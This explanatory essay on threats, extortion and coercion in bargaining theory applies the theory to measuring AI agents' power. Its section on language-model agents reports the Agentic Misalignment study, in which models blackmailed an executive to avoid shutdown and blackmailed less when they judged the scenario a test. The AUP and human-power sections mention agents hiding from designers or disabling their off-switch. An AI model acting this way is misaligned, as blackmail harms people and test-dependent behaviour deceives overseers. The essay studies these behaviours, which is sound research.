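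The lender and the bandits get the same results in every column except the one for the default. Their payoffs can also be the same. Suppose the house is worth 10 to the borrower, and the lender would clear 5 by seizing and selling it. As with the harvest, seizure gives one side 0 and the other 5, and leaving things alone gives them 10 and 0. The ROSE value is 5 each in both cases, so the recommended payment to the lender and the recommended tribute to the bandits are both 5. The cases differ because the borrower signed a contract years ago. Under a default that takes this contract into account, the lender can seize the house but the bandits can't seize the grain.

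A vow to reject unfair splits is awkward for people who advise refusing all threats, because the vow is itself a commitment to do something costly in order to change another person's behaviour. Defenders of the vow reply that in the $10 ultimatum game it lets both players have $5, the most that two equally placed players could both expect. They object to using a vow to get more than this at the other player's expense.

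Like graded refusal, however, the vow needs an outside standard of fairness, since a responder could just as easily vow to reject anything below $9. Agreeing on a standard is harder when the players have done unequal work. For example, two players might earn 12 tokens together, with one putting in effort worth 3 and the other effort worth 1. An equal split gives them 6 each, a split in proportion to effort gives them 9 and 3, and a split that equalises their gains after subtracting effort gives them 7 and 5. A player who sincerely favours one of these splits may see a demand for another as extortion.

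The ROSE value does not settle the question either because, as with naming a price, it depends on whether the vow counts as a move. Each player gets $5 if the responder can choose a minimum offer in advance, but the proposer gets all $10 if the responder can only say yes or no.

### Extortion by reward

A threat does not have to look like a punishment. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which an extortioner threatens to give someone money. In its first example, Row and Column choose at the same time, and each cell shows Row's payoff first.

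| | Column picks left | Column picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Row picks bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Both players do best in the bottom right cell, and bottom is Row's best move and right is Column's, whatever the other does. An outsider now makes a binding commitment, telling Row, "Give me 2, or I will give Column 3 whenever Column picks left." If Row refuses, left becomes better for Column by 1 in both rows. Row's best move is still bottom, so Row gets 6 and Column gets 11. If Row pays, Column still picks right, and Row keeps 8. Row therefore pays, and the outsider earns 2 without giving anyone anything. This works with any fee below 4 and any reward above 2.

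The target can even be the person who would receive the reward. Ramírez and colleagues change Column's payoffs in the top row to 6 for left and 4 for right, so Column now prefers left if Row picks top. The outsider says to Row, "Give me 2, or I will give you 3 whenever you pick top." If Row refuses to pay, the reward makes top worth more than bottom whatever Column does. Column expects this and picks left, so Row gets 4 plus the reward of 3, for a total of 7. Row would do better to pay the fee and keep 8. The scheme would fail if Row could commit to refusing the reward.

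The 2025 paper counts two-by-two games by how the two players rank the four outcomes. It finds that 56.25 per cent of these games are vulnerable to the scheme when the reward would go to the other player, and about 16.7 per cent when it would go to the target. The target must have something to lose, so the most vulnerable games are those in which both players already get their best outcome. The calculation assumes that players are self-interested, understand the game and expect each other to act rationally.

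Ramírez and colleagues call the scheme non-coercive because it uses a reward instead of a punishment. But the reward is good for Column and bad for Row. In the first example, refusing takes Row from 10 to 6, so the proposal is a threat by the default test. It is also a threat by the other two tests of the proposal itself, since the outsider would rather not pay Column after a refusal and would not have offered the reward without the prospect of a fee. The reward is also wasteful, because after a refusal the three parties' total, counting the outsider's loss of 3, is 14 instead of 20. The ROSE value's protection against unconditional destruction does not cover the harm to Row, because that harm depends on what Column does next.

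*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the scheme with a different result. Row and Column each get 10 in the original game. Column asks Row for 3 and says she will otherwise give Row 2 whenever Row picks top. Row ends with 7 by paying and 6 by refusing. But Column ends with 12 even if Row refuses, because the reward moves Row to a choice that Column likes better. She would want to offer the reward even if she could not charge a fee, so her proposal is a warning by the contrivance test. Row is still worse off than if she had said nothing, which puts Column in much the same position as the profitable bandits.

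The same paper interprets the scheme in two ways, which repeat the relabelling problem. In one, a government tells a producer of a harmful good to pay a tax or receive a subsidy for producing less. In the other, a dominant firm makes the same proposal to a small rival. Ramírez and colleagues call the first intervention and the second extortion, although the formula is the same. They also simulated players who learn by trial and error. These players did not always reach the predicted outcome, and when they didn't, an outsider could lose by making the proposal.

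Other work on conditional payments helps explain why such schemes are attractive. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) proves that a player who can commit first to payments and to a random mixture of actions never does worse than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. The result does not cover how the other player fares. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), which studies how payments affect advice between people such as buyers and sellers, finds that the ability to commit to payments can undo an efficient equilibrium. A player may profit by steering the other towards an outcome that gives the first player more but has a lower total payoff. This can happen without either player threatening a punishment.

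### What each test needs besides payoffs

The commitment test comes close to using payoffs alone, since it compares what the speaker would get, after a refusal, from acting and from not acting. But a speaker can change those payoffs in advance, as Bob did with his deposit, so the test also requires knowing how the speaker came to have them.

To apply the default test, someone has to choose a baseline outcome from which to measure gains and losses. A baseline based on ownership distinguishes Bob's gift from his theft, and one based on a contract distinguishes the lender from the bandits. An arbitrator who accepts the wrong baseline will misclassify both sides' proposals, even if the payoffs are accurate.

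The contrivance test requires predicting what the actor would do if nobody could learn of the act and respond to it. If Bob only wants to maximise his own payoff and the table lists all his options, we can calculate that he would take Alice's money but would not pay to burn it. Real people also act from anger, habit and concern for their reputation, so the prediction depends on which of these motives would remain. A payoff rule such as the ROSE value avoids this prediction but requires a complete list of moves, including any that let someone name a price or make a vow.

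The default and contrivance tests are more useful together, because together they distinguish cases that call for different responses. When a harm is contrived and leaves the target below a rightful default, as with the robber or Wreck, a known policy of refusal can remove the reason to threaten it. When the harm leaves the target below that default but would happen anyway, as with the bandits, refusal achieves little, and the target needs protection or a law that makes the harm unprofitable. When a refusal to deal is contrived but leaves the other party no worse off than before, the parties are usually haggling and need an acceptable way to divide the gains.

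## Evidence on how people, states and AI agents respond to threats

Nash's 1953 theory implies that bargainers get more when they have the power to harm the other side. Refusal policies and the ROSE value depend on a second claim, that people will put less into threats if they gain less from them. Economists and political scientists have examined both claims with formal models, experiments and records of crises between states.

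### Arming before a negotiation

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties who claim the same land. Each divides its labour between making guns and working the land. If they fight, the winner takes all the disputed land, and more guns mean a better chance of winning. Extra land adds less and less to output, so both would rather divide the land than gamble on getting all of it. They always settle, but they arm first because they cannot make an enforceable agreement to limit their guns.

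A party's threat payoff is what it expects from fighting. Its ideal payoff is the most it could get while leaving the other party just willing to settle. The model compares three rules for dividing the land:

- *Split-the-surplus* gives both parties the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- *Equal sacrifice* leaves both parties the same distance below their ideal payoffs.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* solution moves both parties the same fraction of the way from their threat payoffs to their ideal payoffs.

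Anbarci and colleagues proved that two identical parties make the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice. The more guns a rule leads them to make, the lower their final payoffs. For example, suppose each party has 100 units of labour and no land of its own, and they dispute 100 units of land. Output is the square root of land times labour, and a party's chance of winning equals its share of the guns.

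| Rule | Guns made by each party | Butter produced by each party |
|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 45 | 52 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35 | 57 |
| Equal sacrifice | 27 | 60 |
| No guns possible | 0 | 71 |

Identical parties each get half the land under every rule, so the labour they spend on guns is wasted. The rules differ in how much land a party could gain by making one more gun than the other. Under split-the-surplus, the extra gun increases its maker's share by raising the maker's threat payoff and lowering the rival's. Under equal sacrifice, the extra gun affects the division only through the ideal payoffs. It lowers the rival's ideal payoff, but also the maker's, because the maker has less labour left to work the land.

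This supports the second claim, provided that the parties follow the rule. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats who denounce threats may help maintain such norms, but they have no data on this. Their proof also covers only identical parties. In numerical examples with unequal parties, equal sacrifice was usually still best for both, but when the parties were very different, sometimes no rule was best for both.

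The result also depends on the assumption that the parties cannot pay each other in a unit they both value equally. If they can, all three rules give the same division. For example, when Bob threatens to Wreck the field, Alice's ideal payoff is 11 and Bob's is 20, and both equal sacrifice and Nash's formula give Alice 0.5 and Bob 9.5. To remove Bob's reason to buy a stronger poison, they would need a rule that differs more from Nash's, such as the ROSE value.

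### An experiment with a nuclear option

Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested whether people gain from being able to do great harm at a cost to themselves. They recruited 742 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of 11 rounds, two players had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by exchanging proposals. They could not send other messages or agree on an exact 50–50 split, and they changed partners every round.

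If they failed to agree, each received a known disagreement payoff of between 30 and 60 tokens. In some rounds these payoffs added up to more than 100, so the pair would do better together by not agreeing. The experiment had three versions:

- In the baseline version, players who failed to agree simply received their disagreement payoffs.
- In the "Nuke" version, one player could respond to a failed negotiation by cutting the other's payoff to 0 and their own to 9.
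- The "Threat" version was the same, except that the holder of this option first had to activate it. If the holder did so during the negotiation, the other player saw a warning.

A player who cares only about money would never use the option, since even the lowest disagreement payoff is 30. Under subgame perfection, having the option should therefore make no difference. But about 15 per cent of holders used it at least once, and fewer than 3 per cent of all negotiations ended that way. When holders explained why, 29 per cent said they wanted to retaliate, 26 per cent said they were curious and 22 per cent said they were angry.

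The option helped its holders get better terms when the players agreed, but didn't significantly change their average earnings over all rounds. Their partners earned about 2.5 tokens less per round than in the baseline. Total payoffs fell by about 3 per cent in the Nuke version and 3.7 per cent in the Threat version.

Some of this loss came from holders using the option, and some from bad agreements. When an agreement would reduce the total payoff, players agreed 10 percentage points more often in the Nuke version than in the baseline (a marginally significant increase), and 24 points more often in the Threat version. When an agreement would raise the total, the option had no significant effect on how often they agreed. Players mostly overestimated how often holders would use the option, and those who expected more use were more likely to agree.

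Holders gained most when their partner had a lot to lose and they had little to lose themselves. When the partner's disagreement payoff was 60 and the holder's was 30, holders in the Threat version earned about 7 tokens more than in the baseline, and their partners earned about 10 less. Nash's formula, which assumes that threats are binding, predicts a gain of 19.5 tokens for the holder, while subgame perfection predicts no gain. The actual gain was between the two, which is plausible if people only partly believe the threat.

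In the Threat version, holders usually activated the option after low offers, and their partners then raised their offers by about 8 tokens on average. Offers also tend to rise as time runs out, but Heinicke and colleagues found that before an activation these partners were offering less than players at the same point in other negotiations, and that they caught up afterwards. A visible threat therefore seems to make a stubborn partner offer more.

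The experiment gives the first claim limited support, since players with the power to harm got better terms in agreements but did not reliably end up richer. It does not test the second claim, because nobody told the players to follow a rule against rewarding threats. The stakes were small, with players earning about $7 on average. The players were not professional negotiators, and they had no reason to build a reputation because each pairing lasted only one round.

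### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

People who deal with each other repeatedly can exert pressure without announcing a threat. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a standard version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better in a single round, but players who meet many times can reward and punish each other.

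Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, showed that one player can fix a relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs. Write *x* for the extortioner's average payoff, *y* for the other player's, and χ for a number greater than 1 that the extortioner picks. The extortioner can ensure that

*x* − 1 = χ(*y* − 1)

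whatever the other player does. The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, so the formula gives the extortioner χ times as much of the gain from cooperation as the other player gets.

The extortioner only has to remember the previous round. With χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extortioner did, 7/26 after only the other player did, and 0 after both defected. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds on average. The extortioner then gets about 3.73 per round and the other player about 1.91. These payoffs exceed 1 by 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1.

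Someone who cares only about their own payoff and can't change the extortioner's strategy should therefore cooperate every time, since always defecting would bring their average down to 1. But for every point they lose by cooperating less, the extortioner loses 3, so they can punish extortion with a relatively small loss to themselves. Two players who both use such a strategy get only 1 each, because each player's gain above 1 can be three times the other's only if both gains are zero.

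In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionate co-players scored higher than each participant they faced, but lower than the generous co-players. Participants refused to cooperate fully with extortionate co-players even though this lowered their own earnings.

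Extortion succeeded as a way to beat the other player, but an extortioner would have earned more by being generous. The participants gave up some of their own payoff to make an unfair demand less profitable, which is similar to graded refusal. This supports part of the second claim, since it shows that people can take the profit out of extortion. But the extortionate strategies were fixed in advance, so the experiment could not show whether an extortioner would have given up in response.

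### Threats between states

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) counted 210 compellent threats between states. A threat qualified if a state demanded a material change and threatened military action if the target refused. He excluded threats against rebel groups, threats made during a war and demands that were only implied. He counted a threat as successful if the target fully complied.

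| Threats | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
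| Challenger made no show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

Stronger challengers succeeded less often than we would expect if power alone made targets give in. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* attributes this to the size of their demands. In his model, two states dispute something worth 1. The coercer demands a share of it, and they go to war if the target refuses. The coercer doesn't know whether the target is "weak", meaning that war would hurt it badly, or "tough". The coercer can make a small demand that either type would accept or a larger one that only a weak target would accept.

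Suppose two sides each have an even chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1. War would reduce the coercer's payoff by 0.2, a weak target's by 0.3 and a tough target's by 0.1. A tough target expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so it will give up as much as 0.6 to avoid it. A weak target will give up as much as 0.8. If there is a 45 per cent chance that the target is tough, the coercer expects about 0.58 from demanding 0.8, so it does better by demanding 0.6, which either type would accept.

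Now suppose the coercer becomes stronger. Its chance of winning rises to 60 per cent, its own cost of war falls to 0.1, and the target's cost rises to 0.36 if weak and 0.12 if tough. The safe demand is then 0.72 and the risky one 0.96. The coercer expects about 0.75 from the risky demand, more than the 0.72 from the safe one, so it makes the risky demand and fails 45 per cent of the time. Its threats fail more often than before, but its expected payoff has risen from 0.6 to about 0.75. Sechser's success rates do not contradict the first claim, because they measure how often targets complied, not how much coercers gained.

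The second part of his explanation is that targets think about later demands. A weak target that gives in reveals its weakness, so the coercer can demand more next time. In the two-round version of the model, a weak target therefore refuses some demands that it would accept if it expected no others. Sechser (2010) argued in *Goliath's Curse* that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much giving in would damage the target's reputation, so they neither reduce their demands enough nor offer enough compensation. His example was the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded territory and bases to protect Leningrad, Finland refused, and the war that followed may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

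Power makes a state's threats more credible, but it makes the state's promises of restraint less credible, and a target needs those promises too. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) identifies this problem and examines it in a survey experiment with US citizens.

This work also supports the second claim in theory. In Sechser's model, a coercer that believes its target is probably tough makes the smaller demand. A reputation for refusing can therefore protect a target even when it complies, because the target gives up less. The success rates do not test this prediction, since they do not measure the size of the demands or the coercer's beliefs.

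The figures also warrant caution because they compare only two variables at a time, and Sechser warned that they are no substitute for an analysis of several factors. States choose when to make threats, and a powerful state may get its way without an explicit demand, in which case the data would omit its success. A critic on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, objected that the data, taken at face value, would make military weakness an advantage in coercion.

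Other estimates of the success rate are somewhat lower. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts it at 35 per cent for compellence in general, and *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) puts it at 30 per cent for nuclear compellence. Researchers disagree about whether nuclear weapons help. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 compellent threats, finds that nuclear states had no more success than others, even against targets with weaker arsenals. It argues that nuclear punishment would harm the challenger's own interests too much to be a credible threat when its survival is not at stake. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help in crises where the two sides did not take it into account from the start.

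### Language-model agents

Some experiments have tested whether language models give in to threats. In the surrogate-goal experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, the older models differed so much in whether they gave in that the results don't support a general claim that AI agents resist or obey threats, even for the models in that study.

AI models can also make threats. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all five.

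The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these rates do not show how often models would make threats in ordinary use. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded it was, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that the situation was a test.

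Neither study gives much support to either claim. The blackmail test recorded whether a model made a threat, but no real person had to decide whether to give in, so the test couldn't measure what the threat would have gained. The surrogate-goal experiments measured how often models yielded to threats that the researchers had written in advance. Testing the second claim would require threateners who could learn that a model refuses to give in and then decide whether to keep threatening it.

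## Could these tools add coercion to measures of an AI agent's power?

Researchers who want to limit an AI agent's power need a way to measure it, and the best-known measures depend only on what the agent can do. If Bob is an AI agent that manages the field, such a measure can give him the same score whether Alice pays him to get a benefit or because she is afraid. Bargaining theory offers several ways to distinguish these cases, but each needs information about Alice that the best-known measures don't use.

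### What empowerment counts

The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. The term comes from communication theory. If we treat the agent's action as a message and the later state as the received signal, the *mutual information* between them is the number of bits that the state reveals about the action. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

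empowerment = max I(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is the later state, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions. An agent whose actions change nothing has an empowerment of zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent that can reliably bring about any of *N* distinguishable states has an empowerment of log₂ *N* bits. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

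Bob can Build, Share or Wreck, and the field shows afterwards which he chose. His empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and without Wreck it would be 1 bit. The difference is the same whether Wreck lowers Alice's payoff by 10, lowers it by 1,000 or raises it, because empowerment doesn't depend on her payoff. It does depend on how reliably Wreck works and what Bob's sensors can detect. If Wreck worked only half the time and otherwise left the field looking as if Bob had Built, his empowerment would be about 1.17 bits. If his sensors couldn't distinguish a wrecked field from a built one, Wreck would add nothing to his empowerment, although Alice would suffer just as much.

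A related measure, POWER, has the same limitation. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and others, bases it on how well an agent could do on average across a range of possible goals. The definition excludes the reward for the agent's current state because power should reflect only the ability to shape future states, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains. Suppose Bob's reward for each outcome is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The best of three outcomes is then worth 0.75 on average, and the best of two is worth about 0.67. Losing Wreck therefore lowers Bob's average by the same amount no matter how much Wreck would hurt Alice.

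### What attainable utility preservation counts

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is a way to discourage an agent from causing damage that its designers forgot to prohibit. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, had designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do at that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty compares this with how well it could do after taking no action, written ∅:

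penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus λ times the scaled penalty, which is the penalty divided by a factor such as the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅). A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. In small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals discouraged side effects.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent that expected its designers to switch it off could hide from them without penalty, because staying on would increase its ability to achieve its other goals.

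Suppose Bob's only auxiliary goal is to hold money, and he could reach 20 if he did nothing. A payment of 5 from Alice raises this to 25, so the penalty is 5. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, he loses 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17, from his reward. He loses the same amount whether Alice pays him to Share or pays him not to Wreck.

AUP would penalise Bob for Wrecking the field if this changed his ability to pursue his auxiliary goals, but he doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. The penalty might discourage him from leaving a deposit with a neighbour to make his threat credible, since the deposit ties up his money. It would equally discourage him from leaving a deposit to guarantee an honest sale.

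The penalty also depends on a default, and Turner and colleagues considered several. If the default is the starting state, an agent is penalised even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the default is what would have happened had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal could collect its reward and then destroy the vase to restore the default. Turner and colleagues therefore compared acting with not acting at each step.

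Doing nothing is a poor default for some threats. Suppose an agent that heats a building tells the tenants it will stop unless they pay. If they refuse, it can carry out the threat by doing nothing, which never incurs a penalty.

Delayed effects cause another difficulty. In one of the simulated worlds, the agent could disable its off-switch at either of two steps. Disabling it at the first step incurred only a small penalty, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the next. Turner and colleagues solved this by simulating several steps ahead. Evaluating a threat this way would require simulating Alice's decision about whether to pay.

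Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise AUP for measuring what an action forecloses from the agent's perspective instead of what people can do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running. A designer could choose a function that scores Alice's prospects as well as Bob's, but would first have to decide how to measure them.

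### Harsanyi's measure of social power

By the early 1960s, several social scientists had proposed measuring one person's power over another by the changes the first could cause in the second's behaviour. Harsanyi (1962) argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining games* that the measure should also include what it costs the first person to acquire and use the power, and what it costs the second person not to comply. He called the cost of not complying the *strength* of the power.

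Suppose Bob asks Alice for 7.5 in return for choosing Share. If he would otherwise choose Build, refusing leaves her with 0 instead of 0.5, so his power over her has a strength of 0.5. If he would otherwise choose Wreck, refusing leaves her with -10 instead of 0.5, so the strength is 10.5. Unlike empowerment, this measure gives the two proposals different scores.

But a large benefit can have the same strength as a threat. If Share were worth 18 to Alice instead of 8, she would get 10.5 by paying 7.5 and 0 if Bob Built. Harsanyi's measure would again give a strength of 10.5, although Bob would only be selling her something she wanted very much. We would still need a default to say which of the two proposals is coercive.

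Harsanyi used a different, game-theoretic measure for situations where both parties can put pressure on each other, and extended the approach to larger groups in *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (1962). *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) presents a measure designed for any game, which scores a player by how much changes in the player's preferences affect the outcome. This measure describes influence within a bargain, but that influence can come from either rewards or threats.

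### Subtracting what harmful options earn

One way to add coercion to a power measure is to calculate how much an agent gains from being able to do harm. We can take Bob's settlement with all his options and subtract his settlement without the harmful ones. Bob gets 9.5 if he can Wreck and 7 if he can't, so he gains 2.5 from having that option. This calculation is an illustration built from Nash's theory, not a published measure of AI power.

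The result depends on how far Bob can commit himself:

| What Bob can commit to | His payoff with Wreck | His payoff without Wreck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair trade, but no threat | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A threat, followed by bargaining over the price | 9.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| A threat and a price, before Alice can respond | Almost 20 | Almost 10 | About 10 |

Wreck is the same in every row, so an evaluator who measured only what Bob can do to the field would have no basis for choosing among 0, 2.5 and 10. The evaluator would also have to find out whether Bob can bind himself, for example by handing control to a program he cannot change.

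The reference point matters as much as the commitment. If we used Bob's ROSE value of 4 as the reference, the difference would be 9.5 − 4 = 5.5. But 3 of this is Bob's half of the ordinary gains from trade, which he would receive in the plain bargain even if he couldn't Wreck, so we would be counting ordinary profit as a gain from coercion. Using the ROSE value for both settlements makes the difference 0 for Wreck but 10 for Steal.

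We also have to decide which options count as harmful. If an option counts as harmful when it leaves Alice below her no-deal payoff of 0, we remove only Wreck. If it counts as harmful when it leaves her worse off than Share would, we also remove Build. Bob could then only Share, which gives him 2, and the difference would be 7.5, the entire price that Alice pays.

The subtraction also gives a questionable result for self-defence. Under the coco value, being able to guard gold from a thief raises the owner's payoff from 0 to 4.5. If guarding counts as harmful, the owner appears to have coerced the thief. By the relabelling argument, payoffs alone can't correct this, so the evaluator has to know who owns the gold.

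### Ignoring the power to destroy

Diffractor's threat-resistance axiom suggests a different correction: requiring that the agent's score stay the same when a player gains a button that destroys other players' payoffs without reducing its own. Diffractor published the axiom for bargaining solutions, and it is applied to measures of an AI agent's power here only as an illustration.

Empowerment fails this requirement. If Bob had a button that visibly destroyed Alice's savings, and could press it alongside any of his three actions, he could produce six distinguishable outcomes instead of three. His empowerment would rise from 1.58 to 2.58 bits. Using Bob's ROSE value as his power score would satisfy the requirement, because he would score 4 with or without the button, and with or without Wreck.

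This is a serious drawback for a safety evaluation. The axiom is about how much a player should earn from being able to destroy things, but an evaluator also wants to know how much the agent could destroy. An agent that can press the button by mistake, or out of something like spite, is dangerous even if nobody pays it. Some people in Heinicke and colleagues' bargaining experiment destroyed their partner's payoff even though it cost them money.

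Some researchers have therefore wanted measures of power to include destructive ability. Turner and colleagues describe an earlier suggestion to avoid side effects by minimising an agent's empowerment, because an agent with more control over the world tends to have larger side effects. They rejected the suggestion because empowerment depends too much on how the designer describes the agent's actions, but the reason for limiting an agent's control still applies.

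It would be better to report both the most harm that Bob could do to Alice and how much he gains from that ability. The harm is 10 if we measure from Build. The gain is 2.5 under Nash's theory and should be 0 if the parties follow the ROSE value. A regulator could use the harm figure to decide how closely to supervise Bob, and the gain figure to judge whether he has a reason to make threats. Both figures require an estimate of Alice's payoffs. A score of 0 for buttons that Bob loses nothing by pressing would not prove that he cannot profit from threats, because Bob could still gain from some threats under the ROSE value when their harm depends on what the other player does.

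### Removing other people's responses

An evaluator could adapt Elhauge's test for contrived threats to an AI agent by asking whether the agent would still choose the harmful act if nobody could respond to it. Elhauge published the test for use in courts. Using it to score an AI agent's power is another example constructed for illustration.

If Alice can't respond, Bob Builds. The test therefore flags a plan to Wreck, but not an ordinary offer to Share if Alice pays and Build if she doesn't.

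This approach has a practical advantage over the other two. With one agent and one target, removing the target's responses turns the game into an ordinary decision problem, so an evaluator doesn't need to choose a bargaining solution. The evaluator might also be able to run the agent in a copy of its environment where the target can't see what it does, and compare its behaviour in the two versions.

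The comparison could still mislead the evaluator if the agent recognises the copy as artificial. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far less often when it concluded that the situation was a test. The evaluator could mistake a similar change in behaviour for an effect of removing the responses.

It is also not obvious which responses to remove. In the *Alaska Packers* case, the fishermen would have kept working for their agreed wages if they had been unable to demand more. But wages are also a response by the company to their work. If we removed the wages too, the fishermen would have gone home, and their threat to stop work would count as a warning. The evaluator therefore has to keep the responses the parties had already agreed on and remove only those the threat was meant to produce.

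Finally, the test does not detect harm that directly leaves the agent better off, such as Steal or the bandits' raid. An agent whose designers trained it to enjoy fouling fields would also pass, unless the evaluator looked at why they had trained it that way. The test could help identify agents that do harm to gain leverage, but an evaluator would need another measure for agents that do harm for its direct benefits.

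### Measuring other people's power directly

Other researchers have approached the problem from the opposite side. Instead of correcting a measure of the agent's power, they measure what the agent does to the power of the people around it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed giving an AI system the goal of increasing human power. For each goal *g* that a person might have, the system estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that the person could achieve it. The person's power is then

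*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²

Someone who can choose with certainty among *k* different goals has log₂ *k* bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, but one who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

The system does not need to know what anyone actually wants, which Heitzig and Potham regard as an advantage because people's goals change and are hard to infer. But coercion works through what people want. Suppose Alice's possible goals are that Bob Builds, Shares or Wrecks, and that Bob always does what he says:

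| What Bob says | What Alice can bring about | Her power in bits | Her payoff after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Build | 0 | 0 |
| He will Share if she pays and Build if she doesn't | Share or Build | 1 | 3 |
| He will Share if she pays and Wreck if she doesn't | Share or Wreck | 1 | 0.5 |

By this measure, Bob's threat gives Alice as much power as his offer, and more than she had before he spoke. Her own empowerment over the field has the same values. Adding her payoff would not identify the threat either, because the 0.5 she gets under the threat is still more than the 0 she gets without a deal. The harm appears only if we compare her 0.5 with the 3 she would have got in the plain bargain.

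This example covers a single decision, but Heitzig and Potham also count people's power over time. Alice's long-term score would fall if Wreck ruined the field permanently, or if the payment left her unable to do other things. Their measure can therefore detect coercion that reduces people's future options, but not coercion that only leaves them with worse options.

They rely mainly on the goal they give the system to protect against coercion. A system in Bob's place would have no reason to extort money for itself, and could give Alice 1.58 bits by letting her choose among all three uses of the field. It would also have a reason to make commitments, because it assumes that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. When it adds up the power of several people, it gives extra weight to people who have little. No gain to someone who already has at least 1 bit can make up for reducing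 another person from 1 bit to 0.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the system might have incentives to give people false beliefs about each other, if this helped them achieve more goals, and to disable its own off-switch, if it estimated that it was useful enough. In their tests in a small simulated world, the system learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs. This shows the goal can produce helpful behaviour, but the simulation had only one person and did not test how the system responds to threats.

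Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that increase one person's empowerment at another's expense. They gave the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, making it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. They define a bystander's disempowerment as

*D* = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

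The reference point could be an assistant that acts at random. In simulated worlds where an assistant moved boxes to help a user, 27 to 96 per cent of layouts produced disempowerment, depending on the conditions. The rate changed with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage.

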